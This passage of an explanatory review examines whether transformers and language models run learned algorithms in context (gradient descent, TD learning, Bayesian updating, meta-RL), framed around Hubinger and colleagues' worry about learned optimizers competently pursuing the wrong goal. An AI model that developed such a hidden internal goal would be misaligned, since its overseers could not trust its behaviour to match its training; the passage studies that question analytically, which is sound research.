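where sₜ is the item at position t and Φ is the rule that the network is fitting. A low value means that the rule fits the prompt. The objective does not refer to anything that happens after the prediction, and the network chooses no actions that could bring such a thing about. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about a system that pursues the wrong outcome competently, like the maze agent that heads for red objects. A better fit to past data is not an outcome of that sort.

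The network's internal objective can still differ from what the task requires. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence predictors regression prompts that alternate inputs and answers. The first layer still paired every item with the next one, so it also paired each answer with the unrelated input that followed. With the earlier example, the prompt would read 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, and the network would fit the pairs 1→2, 2→2, 2→4 and 4→3. The least-squares weight for those pairs is 1.04, so the network would predict about 3.1 instead of the correct answer, 6.

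In the experiments, predictions improved as the prompts grew longer but stayed worse than those from proper regression. Training a single separator token to go between the pairs improved the predictions considerably. The learned objective worked well in training but poorly elsewhere, and the result was a bad estimate, with no sign of a separate goal.

### Pretrained language models

The 2022 paper proposed that language models learn from their prompts by similar mechanisms, though it said its findings would probably explain only part of a complex process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the evidence is not enough to support this hypothesis. They distinguish two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some set of transformer weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is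 that this equivalence holds for any model pretrained on natural text and any well-defined task. The constructions and regression experiments provide evidence only about the first claim.

One of their weaker objections to the constructions is that the 2022 construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, while the matrices in LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, are much less sparse. Sparsity is a poor test because, as von Oswald's group had noted, only certain products of the matrices have to match those in the construction. A network that stored the same quantities in rotated coordinates would have few zeros.

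Their point about the number of examples is better. The construction divides the step size by the number of examples but doesn't specify how a network would find that number. Without the division, a layer tuned for short prompts fails on long ones. If the prompt in the worked example contained each point five times, a step of 0.1 would take the weight from 0 to 5, far past the true value of 2.

Shen and colleagues also tested LLaMa-7B. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. The researchers put eight labelled news items in the prompt in ten different orders, and the model's output varied much more than when they trained the model on the same items by gradient descent. It also varied more than under two versions of gradient descent that can depend on order. This rules out exact equivalence with a method that ignores order, but not a rough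 internal version of gradient descent, which could easily be sensitive to the position of each example.

In another test, the researchers gave the model up to eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same examples, and compared the ten most probable next tokens. The prompted and fine-tuned models' lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. However, the lists from most pairs of fine-tuned models, trained for different lengths of time or with different step sizes, also overlapped little, so a poor match between fine-tuning and in-context learning is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. The researchers also could not check every part of the model that might serve as the internal learner, and they conclude that equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

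A simpler reason for doubt is that many prompts contain too little information to learn from. Garg and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs *maison* with "house" and *chat* with "cat", then ends with *chien* for the model to translate. Fitting a curve to two word pairs could not produce "dog", so the model must already know the word. The examples only help it recognize that the task is translation from French, which in Abram Demski's terms is locating a task.

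Shen's figures are consistent with that explanation. On four language tasks, fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49%, and fine-tuning on 512 gave 65% to 75%. The researchers report that gradient descent needed many more examples to do about as well as a short prompt.

Studies of attention heads in language models also favour recognition. *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that Yin and Steinhardt compared two types of head. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, while function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task. In larger models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. These findings give no particular reason to think that a model forms this representation through gradient-like steps, although it could in principle.

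### When training produces a general learner, and when it loses one

Researchers can use regression to measure the difference between locating a task and learning one. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on a limited number of different weight lists, then tested it on new ones. Each input had eight numbers, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the answers were slightly noisy.

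The study compared its transformers with two ideal learners. The first averages the regression weights of the training tasks, giving more influence to tasks that fit the prompt better. The second is ridge regression, which allows for every possible task. Suppose training included only the slopes 1 and 4, and the prompt contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). At the study's noise level, the first learner gives almost all the influence to slope 1 and predicts about 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression predicts about 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6.

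With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the learner that knows only those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. The researchers found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Training on more data from the same tasks made the network more like the learner that knows only those tasks if their number was below the threshold, but better at new tasks if it was above.

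This complicates Ortega and colleagues' theory that a fully trained network becomes Bayesian about its training distribution. A network that had reached the minimum of its training loss would have favoured the tasks it was trained on, however many there were. The networks above the threshold learned new tasks because they did not reach that minimum. The threshold was lower with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and higher in deeper or wider networks.

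A general learner can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained labelled examples of the right character, so the network could copy the label from the prompt. Each character also kept the same label during training, so the network could instead memorize the labels in its weights. To find out which it was doing, the researchers tested it on prompts with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works.

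Copying appeared first, but with much longer training memorized labels gradually replaced it, while the training loss continued to fall. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million. Deeper networks lost the ability to copy at about the same rate. More kinds of character slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. The same decline occurred when the researchers replaced the images with token representations from LLaMa models. However, the tasks were still artificial, and the network could have memorized every answer it needed. A language model's prompts constantly contain names and facts that it cannot have stored, so it continues to benefit from using the prompt.

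Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found circuits that help explain both results. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a limited number of Markov chains, which are random processes where the current state sets the probabilities of the next. To trace the circuits, they cut connections between parts of the network one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

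One circuit is an induction head. It finds earlier occurrences of the current state, counts what followed them, and predicts the next state from those counts, which works for any chain. Another circuit uses a summary of the whole sequence to identify which training chain produced it, then retrieves that chain's probabilities from the weights. It needs a shorter sequence than the induction head to predict well, but in these networks it failed on new chains. Both circuits adapt to the prompt with the weights fixed, and neither takes gradient steps.

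The circuit a network ended up with depended on the number of training chains. With few chains, the memorizing circuit formed first and the general one never appeared. With an intermediate number, the general circuit formed first and the memorizing circuit later replaced it, much as in Singh's experiment. Above a second threshold, the general circuit seemed to last indefinitely, apparently because the network could no longer store and retrieve the chains reliably.

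Gibson and colleagues also built a simplified model of the memorizing circuit and found that, with certain architectures, it too can predict new chains as well as possible. Success on new chains would therefore not show which mechanism a network was using.

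## Language models that are shown rewards in their context

Developers train general-purpose language models to predict text and then to follow instructions, not to solve a series of new bandit problems. To test whether such a model can learn from rewards, an experimenter can only describe a game in the prompt, list the choices made so far with their payoffs, and ask for the next choice. If the model's choices improve over the rounds, they do so without the training that made adaptation so predictable in the bandit agents. The evidence also comes from the kind of system people worry about, so it applies to their concerns more directly than a result from a network of 48 units.

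If a language model's choices improved as it saw more rewards in its context, that would show that it adapts. To support the claim that it runs a learned algorithm, experiments would also have to show that the rewards cause the improvement and that an identifiable mechanism inside the model uses them to make better choices.

### Bandits played through a prompt

In early tests, language models explored poorly. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 repeatedly choose among five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. They tried dozens of combinations of model and prompt. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the prompt hinted that it should explore, summarized past results and let it reason before answering. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing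 the best button in more than 60% of its 500-choice games.

The summary listed the number of pulls and the average payoff for each button, which is effectively a bandit player's belief state. The experimenters' software had therefore done the updating, and GPT-4 only had to use these figures to choose a button. It failed when it received the raw list of results instead, with everything else unchanged.

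Some newer models do better, at least on an easier test. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25 on average. They scaled regret so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. They also varied the names of the arms, using either neutral names, which were random strings, or rank names. The rank names were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which either matched the payoffs or had the top and bottom names swapped. The table gives the range of regret across three versions of the story around the game.

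| Player | Neutral names | Matching rank names | Swapped rank names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| UCB (cannot see names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the arms have neutral names, two of the three models match UCB. They must be using the rewards, because the names are random strings that carry no information about the arms. But the payoffs in these results had no noise, so one pull of each arm was enough to identify the best, and the prompt again summarized the history. Matching UCB here is much easier than playing the noisy 2024 game well from a raw list.

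In one version with swapped names, OLMo chose the worst arm at every turn. A player who believed the names would have no reason to try another arm, since a payoff of 25 from the arm called "Highest" gives no hint that another arm pays 75, so this isn't quite a failure to learn. Austin and colleagues also found that the models explored much more when the payoffs were negative, as if they had an idea of what a good reward looks like. The 2016 agents received only numbers and had only their training distribution to rely on. A language model also has associations with the words, and in these games those associations can determine its choice before any learning starts.

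*In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model with agents trained by meta-RL. Claude 1.2 played pairs of slot machines in four imaginary casinos, 24 visits to each, working from a raw list of results. Its average regret per choice fell from 0.09 dollars on the first visit to 0.05 on the last. The researchers then fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to its choices, with one learning rate for results that were better than expected (0.86) and another for results that were worse (0.08). At those rates, one 50-cent win raises a machine's estimated value from 0.25 dollars to about 0.47, and it takes eight losses in a row to bring the estimate back below 0.25.

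When the prompt also revealed what the unchosen machine would have paid, the model showed the opposite asymmetry for that machine, learning more from bad news than from good. The asymmetry disappeared for plays that the prompt attributed to someone else. Small transformers that the same group trained by meta-RL on these tasks showed all three effects, as had people in earlier experiments.

The match is weak evidence that the language model and the trained agents run the same algorithm. The trained agents outperformed both people and the language model, so the uneven rates probably result from describing a good strategy with too simple a rule. Any player that sticks with an early winner would show a similar pattern. The language model had also learned from text written by people, who share the pattern.

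### An error signal that looks ahead

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked beyond a model's choices for a learning signal inside it. They looked for the signal used in temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method for tasks in which a reward arrives only after several steps.

The learner keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward for each action in each situation. After acting, it does not wait to see how everything turns out. It treats its own best estimate for the next situation as a stand-in for the rewards still to come:

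TD error = reward + γ · (best Q in the next situation) − (old Q),

Q ← Q + α · TD error.

Here α is the learning rate and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. When γ is 0, the learner ignores later rewards and the rule reduces to Rescorla–Wagner.

Suppose a learner makes two choices in each episode of a game. Going left at the start leads to an apple and earns nothing. Going right at the apple then earns 9 points and ends the episode. The learner begins with value estimates of 2 for going left at the start and 6 for going right at the apple, with discount factor γ = 1 and learning rate α = 0.1.

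| Episode and choice | Old estimate | Reward | Best estimate afterwards | TD error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left at the start | 2.0 | 0 | 6.0 | +4.0 | 2.4 |
| 1, right at the apple | 6.0 | 9 | 0 | +3.0 | 6.3 |
| 2, left at the start | 2.4 | 0 | 6.3 | +3.9 | 2.79 |

The first choice earns no points, yet its error is +4 because it led to a better position than the learner had expected. A signal that measured only points would be zero here. Over many episodes, the learner comes to credit the value of the 9 points to the choice that made them possible.

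### Finding the signal in Llama

Demircan's group gave a game of this form to Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. The prompt contained an instruction to collect as many points as possible and a list of all earlier episodes. The researchers chose actions at random for the first seven of 30 episodes, and Llama chose them for the rest. Across 100 runs, the 70B model scored well above chance and often found the best pair of actions, while the 8-billion-weight version stayed near chance.

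TD learning described Llama's choices better than a version that ignored future reward. An average run was about four times as probable under TD learning, a difference that is modest for one run but substantial over 100 runs. A rule of repeating frequent actions predicted the choices worse than chance, and a rule of copying the best episode so far also fitted less well than TD learning.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to study Llama's internal representations. At each of its 80 layers, Llama represents every token as 8,192 numbers, in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct those numbers from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one concept. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and task, then checked whether any feature's activation rose and fell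 with the TD errors of a simulated learner.

In the first task, the feature that best matched the TD error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Its activation jumped when an unexpected reward arrived and when the experimenters changed where an action led. But that correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers picked the feature because its correlation was the highest among dozens of active features in each of many layers. With that many candidates, some feature was bound to correlate with the TD error to some extent.

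They therefore set this one feature to zero before each choice. Llama's scores fell significantly, and its choices became less like those of a TD learner. Zeroing the layer's least TD-correlated feature did not make Llama's choices less like a TD learner's. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 weakened the representations of both TD errors and values in later layers.

This is much stronger evidence than the correlation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers would find a TD-like feature in 95% of models that use TD learning and in 60% of those that do not, since any model that follows the game will represent quantities that track surprise. Finding the feature then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises a 30% credence that the model uses TD learning to 40%. Suppose also that removing the feature would selectively impair learning with a probability of 0.8 in the first kind of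 model and 0.2 in the second. Observing that impairment has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the same 30% credence to 63%.

The 60% is a plausible guess. Demircan's group repeated most of their analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Both models played the two-choice game worse than Llama, but they contained features that correlated with TD errors about as strongly as Llama's did. So a model can contain such a feature and still make poor use of it, much as untrained recurrent networks contained recoverable counts.

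In the second task, Llama was given the record of a separate Q-learning agent learning to cross a five-by-five grid, and it predicted the agent's next move. The agent learned by the TD rule above. Llama's predictions were better with the true rewards in the record than with random ones, so it was not just memorizing the route. On a larger grid with a new starting point each episode, the accuracy of copying the best episode dropped to about chance, while Llama's predictions still improved. Removing four TD-like features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75, made its predictions significantly worse, and removing control features had little effect.

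The third task contained no rewards. Llama read a random walk over 15 words, arranged in three clusters, and predicted the next word. Each word had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%. TD learning can also estimate how often each word will come up in the future, and the features tracked that estimate (0.62) better than a simple table of observed transitions (0.49). Removing one feature cut the accuracy to 18.9%. Guessing would give about 6.7%, so the model lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. Later layers soon recovered a signal like the TD error, so the signal did not depend on that feature alone.

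These experiments are the best evidence so far that a large pretrained model contains part of a recognizable learning algorithm. Unlike the Sokoban studies, though, they do not establish what role the features play. Setting a feature to zero shows that the model needs it, but the model could need it to follow the game rather than as an error signal. A stronger test would increase the feature's value after one particular choice and check whether Llama then favours that choice, just as researchers redirected the Sokoban agent by writing a new route into its memory. The control is also weak, because a feature that does not track the game may have little effect on any of the model's choices.

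Even a complete TD learner inside Llama would support the algorithm claim but not the search claim, because TD learning stores a value for each action and picks one with a high value, without laying out plans and comparing them. The instruction to collect points came from the prompt, and the same kind of signal appeared when Llama was predicting another agent's actions or a walk without rewards. The signal therefore looks more like a general tool for prediction than a sign that the model has its own goal.

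### Swapping the rewards

In the games discussed so far, the reward is nearly the only clue to the right choice. Agents built on language models usually have much more information about their task, such as the full statement of a programming problem. In a common design, the model makes an attempt, receives a score, and sees its earlier attempts and their scores when it tries again. If the model improves, people often call the improvement reinforcement learning in context.

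Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the scores cause the improvement. They kept the earlier attempts in the prompt but flipped the scores so that the worst attempt appeared best, replaced them with random values, or left them out. A system that learns from reward should perform worse when the rewards are wrong.

In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, worked on 40 tasks from each of three sets: the Python problems in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and a set of simulated science exercises. It made up to 50 attempts per task, with a prompt that drew on the growing record of earlier attempts. When shown true scores, it clearly outperformed a model that started afresh each time. It did about as well with random scores or no scores as with true ones, and even flipped scores lowered its performance only slightly.

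On HumanEval+, results on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.037 higher with true scores than with no scores, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.056 to 0.130. The data therefore rule out a large benefit from rewards, but not one of ten percentage points.

A second experiment gave every condition the same five earlier attempts, so that only the scores differed. Six models each worked on 30 problems from each of the two coding sets, which makes 360 pairs of problem and model. Kwon's group sorted the pairs by comparing true scores with random scores, flipped scores and no memory:

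| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement over working without memory | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improvement, but random or flipped scores did at least as well | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improvement, and true scores did best | 14 | 3.9% |

The sorting is weak evidence against learning from reward, even though true scores came out on top in only 14 of the 147 pairs that improved. If rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true scores would beat both random and flipped scores about a third of the time, or in about 49 pairs. The actual count is far lower, so unless true scores did active harm, ties must have been common, and the sorting counts a tie as a case where rewards did not matter. But if a model solves a problem every time once it sees any earlier attempt, all three conditions score 1.0, and nobody can tell whether it used the scores. Each figure also rests on only five samples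 for each of three random seeds.

The 213 pairs without improvement are not evidence about rewards either way, because there was no gain to attribute to the rewards. Most of them come from the smaller models. GPT-5-mini improved on 39 of its 60 problems, and Llama-3.1-8B on only 10.

A third experiment is more informative because it measures how the scores change what the model writes. Kwon's group counted how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced one of ten attempts. When the prompt left out the attempts, 16.3% of the model's programs happened to match one of them. The share rose to 34.3% when the prompt included the attempts without scores, because the model was copying them, though it did not prefer the good ones.

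Adding true scores shifted the copying in the direction expected from reinforcement learning. The model copied the best attempt in 3.0% of cases, up from 1.8% without scores, and the worst in 2.5%, down from 3.1%. Flipping either attempt's score reversed the change in how often the model copied it. But moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt, with its score unchanged, raised its copying rate to about 13%, and an instruction not to repeat earlier failures had almost no effect.

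Kwon and colleagues estimate that showing a score with an attempt, rather than no score, changes log-probability per token by about 14% as much as showing the attempt itself does. Comparing the worst attempt's true score with its flipped score, which captures the full swing a reward can produce, gives about 27% from the same data. The score's effect is still smaller than the attempt's, but it isn't negligible.

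### Why the bandit agents needed their rewards

Removing rewards tests something different in a coding model than in a bandit agent. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input from their bandit agents in 2016, performance fell to chance, because a bandit player without rewards can only guess. A coding model without scores keeps improving, but it still has the problem statement, ten worked attempts, and its own ability to judge whether a program looks right.

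The coding result therefore undermines the common inference that a model is running a reinforcement learning algorithm if it improves when shown its scored attempts. The improvement was nearly as likely without the scores, so it is almost no evidence for that conclusion. Language models can still learn from reward when nothing else will help, as Llama's play in the two-choice game and the neutral-name bandits show.

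It is less clear what the model gets from the attempts. Shuffling their middle lines, or inserting a stray token that broke the syntax, did not measurably worsen results on MBPP+. Showing the model attempts at a different problem halved the average result. This fits the idea that examples help a model identify a task it can already do.

The format of the rewards also matters. In the science exercises, flipping numerical rewards barely hurt performance, but flipping rewards written as words, such as "failure" and "partial success", did hurt it. The researchers did not test very large models, and models trained to learn across episodes may respond differently.

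### Scores that do shift probabilities

Three months before Kwon's paper, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. They proved that an attention layer can add up the outputs in its prompt, weighted by their scores, which resembles a policy gradient update. Like the construction for gradient descent on a line, this proves only that suitable weights exist, so only the experiments bear on real models.

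For each input, the researchers sampled eight outputs from a model, scored them, and put the outputs and their scores in a prompt with an instruction to produce a higher-scoring one. They then measured how much the prompt changed the probability of each output. If the model learns from the scores, the probability of the highest-scoring outputs should increase the most.

Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the gains matches the order of the scores. It equals 1 if the two orders match exactly and is around 0 if they are unrelated. On DROP, a set of reading comprehension questions, the correlations ran from 0.49 for the smallest of five open-weight models to 0.71 for the largest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they ran from 0.52 to 0.74. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the outputs, all ten correlations fell to within 0.03 of zero.

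A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. If the best output became 1% more likely, the next 0.9%, and so on down the list, the correlation would be 1 but the model's behaviour would hardly change. A high correlation is therefore compatible with the small effects that Kwon's group measured, and both studies find that the models respond to the scores.

Position complicates the result. Kaneko and Baldwin listed the outputs in ascending order of score, so the best one always stood last, right before the model's answer. In Kwon's experiment that place alone multiplied the copying of the best attempt by four. The shuffling control might exclude this explanation, but it depends on a detail that the paper leaves out:

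- If the researchers left the outputs in place and correlated the gains with the *true* scores, a result near zero means that position and quality do not produce the pattern by themselves. The displayed numbers must matter.
- If they correlated the gains with the *shuffled* scores on display, a result near zero is awkward for their thesis. A model that follows the displayed numbers should follow shuffled ones as well.

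In a separate control on DROP, ten rounds of this procedure raised the results, averaged across models, by 0.19 when scores were shown and by only 0.02 when they were not. Removing the scores also reduced the correlation from 0.63 to 0.06. If the outputs stayed in the same order, position cannot be the main cause.

Removing the scores eliminated nearly all the improvement on DROP, but Kwon's group detected no such loss on code. The difference between the tasks may explain this. An earlier program shows how to approach a problem even without a score, while a short answer to a reading question may be of little use without an indication of whether it was right. The instructions also differed. One prompt included an explicit request for a higher score, while the coding prompt only mentioned that success rates were included.

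The probability results also conflict. In Kwon's data, including the worst attempt in the prompt raised its log-probability per token by 0.36, while including the best raised its log-probability by only 0.17, even with true scores attached. Kaneko and Baldwin's correlations imply the reverse order. Position in the prompt does not explain the conflict, because the best attempt gained only 0.24 even when it came last. The measures differ, however. One study compared the full prompt with a prompt missing a single attempt, and the other compared it with a prompt containing no examples. A bad program's probability may also have more room to rise because it starts lower.

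Together, the two studies make it very likely that language models respond to rewards in their prompts, but they do not show how much of the improvement in practical agents comes from that response. They also do not show that the response comes from a learned optimizer, because a model trained on many texts in which people imitate praised work would also favor high-scoring examples.

### Whether the learning is Bayesian

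Theory predicts that a fully trained meta-learner will behave like a Bayesian on its training distribution, and some researchers have proposed that language models do the same with the data in a prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on models from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to GPT-4. They used the no-drift condition that small transformers trained on bandit tasks later failed, checking whether a model's predictions changed on average when it was given data it had generated itself.

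In the simplest case, the prompt listed 50 tosses of a biased coin and the model generated more. Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected from exact Bayesian inference, though GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. Models left the range more often over 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted even over the shorter runs.

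Long runs are a harsh test because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of a slip at each step adds up. A model that departs from Bayesian behaviour 1% of the time has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. The failures over short runs are therefore stronger evidence against exact Bayesian inference. They don't rule out a rough approximation, and in the coin experiments the older GPT-3 came closer to it than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did. The researchers suspect that training models to follow instructions may be responsible. If so, later training can weaken statistical behaviour that models learned by predicting text.

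*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, from the Qwen-3 family, by giving them up to 49 points from an unknown curve and asking for the value at a new one. It compared their errors with those of Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method that in this case was given the family of curves the data came from. As the number of points grew, the models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian process regression, and they stayed well below the errors expected from copying the value of the nearest known point.

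However, a model can be accurate without doing Bayesian inference, and the test did not check for drift. Akata and colleagues also examined whether the models seemed biased toward a type of curve, by computing which family of curves made their predictions most probable. Jagged curves did, even when the data came from smooth ones. But the same analysis gave the same result for a Gaussian process built for smooth curves, so at least part of the apparent bias comes from the measure.

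## What changes when meta-training is scaled up

The language models in those experiments had little training in learning from rewards over repeated attempts. Other researchers have applied the 2016 meta-RL method to much larger networks and task sets. A measured trend is a better guide to large systems than a single small result, but how useful it is depends on what the researchers varied, over what range, and what they measured.

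### An agent trained on billions of games

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA, a DeepMind agent with up to 533 million weights. AdA acts in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal and a set of rules, some of them hidden. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can discover the rules in early attempts and apply them in later ones. In training, it had one to six attempts at each task.

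With its weights frozen, AdA attempted 1,000 new tasks. Its last attempt at each task was scored relative to a copy of AdA fine-tuned on those same tasks. With more attempts, this score rose on over 80% of the tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as fast as human players.

| Varied | Range | Effect on the last-attempt score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer weights | 6 million to 265 million | Rose, and more steeply when AdA had more attempts |
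| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 time steps | Rose, and more steeply when AdA had more attempts |
| Pool of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher with the larger pool, especially for the larger network |

The results for model size fall roughly on a power law for the shortfall, which is the gap between AdA's score and the fine-tuned copy's:

1 − score = c · N⁻ᵇ,

where N is the number of weights and c and b are constants. If b were 0.3, for example, doubling the network would remove about 19% of the shortfall. The steeper lines for more attempts mean that b was larger there. Size therefore helped later attempts more than first ones, as one would expect if larger networks are better at learning from experience and not merely better at guessing what to do.

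These curves cover short ranges. The transformer sizes differ by a factor of 44, well below the "two to three orders of magnitude" the paper mentions, and comparing only two task pools shows a direction but not a curve. The largest model was also not always the best choice once the team accounted for the computation it required. Performance on five attempts kept rising as the memory grew from 1,800 time steps to 4,200, which is odd because five attempts take at most 1,500. The team concludes that the network can more easily use activations it has stored explicitly than older information implicit in them, so this curve partly reflects how conveniently the network could store its experience.

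Scale was not sufficient either. A plain recurrent network of the same total size could not adapt in XLand, even though it met every condition that, according to the notes behind the 2020 dispute, makes an inner learning algorithm emerge. Agents also did much worse when the team drew training tasks uniformly instead of favouring those at the edge of the agent's ability.

AdA's failures suggest that it still depended on what it had encountered in training. Human players could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not, and such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the curves show better adaptation to new combinations of familiar elements. The curves also measure only behaviour. Finding forecasts of future reward inside AdA would be weak evidence that planning had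 emerged on its own, because the training algorithm explicitly trained the network to predict rewards and values up to four steps ahead.

### From memorizing tasks to learning them

AdA's smaller pool held 200 million tasks. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) studied meta-training on far fewer in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made their tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by scrambling the images with a random linear transformation and randomly reassigning the ten labels. Each combination of scrambling and labelling was one task. A transformer read labelled images from one task and predicted the label of the next image.

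To find out what the network had learned, they compared its accuracy at the end of a sequence with its accuracy at the start. The pattern changed as the number of training tasks grew:

| Number of training tasks | On familiar tasks | On new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Accurate from the first image | No improvement with examples |
| Medium | Improves with examples | No improvement with examples |
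| Large | Improves with examples | Improves with examples |

With few training tasks, the network memorized them all, presumably because the scrambling of a single image was enough to reveal its task. In the middle range, it needed several examples to identify the task. It learned new tasks only in the last range, which required a large enough network and at least 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks. The regression transformers crossed a similar threshold, but "task" means something different in that experiment. If a network improves only on familiar tasks, that is a sign that it is only identifying which of them it has been given.

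The learned procedure was fairly general. After training on scrambled digits, the transformer was given 99 labelled examples and identified 74% of digits and 62% of images of clothing, where guessing would give 10%. A network trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same 99 examples reached 70% and 51%. The transformer identified only 19% of colour photographs.

Kirsch and colleagues also compared several architectures and found that the number of weights was a poor predictor of success. The size of the state, which is how much information the network can carry from earlier examples to its next prediction, was a better one. A recurrent network's state is a fixed list of numbers, while a transformer's grows with its number of layers and the length of its input. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached only 25% on digits when trained in the same way. The importance of state size fits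 AdA's gains from longer memory, and it means that comparing weight counts can understate how much two systems differ in their capacity to learn from context.

Adding tasks could also delay learning. With many tasks, the training loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply, so extrapolating from the first 30,000 steps would have wrongly predicted that the network would never learn. The plateau was longer with more tasks and shorter with larger training batches, and some runs were still on it when the researchers stopped them at 50,000 steps. Using one fixed labelling for part of every batch removed the plateau, apparently because the network could begin by memorizing something easy.

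### When training teaches an agent not to explore

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes a bandit on which the standard meta-training method fails however long it runs. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arms average zero across games, but in any one game the best of them usually gives more than 0.5. A good player gives up the sure reward for a few pulls to find the best arm, then stays with it.

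Over 100 pulls, Thompson sampling earned 123.3 and UCB 116.8, but RL² averaged only 56.1 across five training runs. In four of those runs, the agent learned to pull only the sure arm and earned exactly 50, so the fifth run must have earned about 80.

A smaller game shows why. It has two arms and lasts ten pulls. The sure arm gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 2 on every pull in half of the games and −2 on every pull in the rest. Ten pulls of the sure arm earn 5. An agent that tries the other arm once and then always picks the better one earns 11.25 on average. But an untrained agent can't use what it finds. If it chooses at random after the first pull, it earns only 2.25 on average, so the outer algorithm makes exploring less likely. Exploring earns more than the sure arm only when the agent picks the better arm on more than about 65% of its later pulls, and an agent that has stopped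 exploring can't practice using what it finds.

Norman and Clune tested the explanation by lowering the sure arm's reward to 0. RL² then did well, even though the change only reduced the available reward. They found the same failure in a maze with three marked places, each of which gave a reward of +1 with a probability of 30% and −1 otherwise. RL² learned to turn on the spot and never visit any of them.

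One remedy, First-Explore, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploring policy is credited only for how well the exploiting policy does afterwards, so any reward it loses while exploring doesn't count against it. First-Explore earned 127.7 on the bandit.

The DeepMind agent of 2016 avoided this trap in the eleven-arm game, where it learned to pull the informative arm despite its low reward. But in that game, a fixed rule was enough to turn the information into reward. In Norman and Clune's bandit, the agent has to compare several arms and return reliably to the best. Norman and Clune suspect that AdA might struggle with such tasks too, since its developers noted that it always maximized reward in the current attempt. If this suspicion is right, AdA's curves describe adaptation in tasks where exploring sacrifices little reward.

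This is evidence against the adaptation claim as a prediction about training. The best policy for this bandit has to use past rewards, as Rohin Shah argued in 2020, but RL did not produce that policy or anything close to it.

### The 2016 recipe applied to language models

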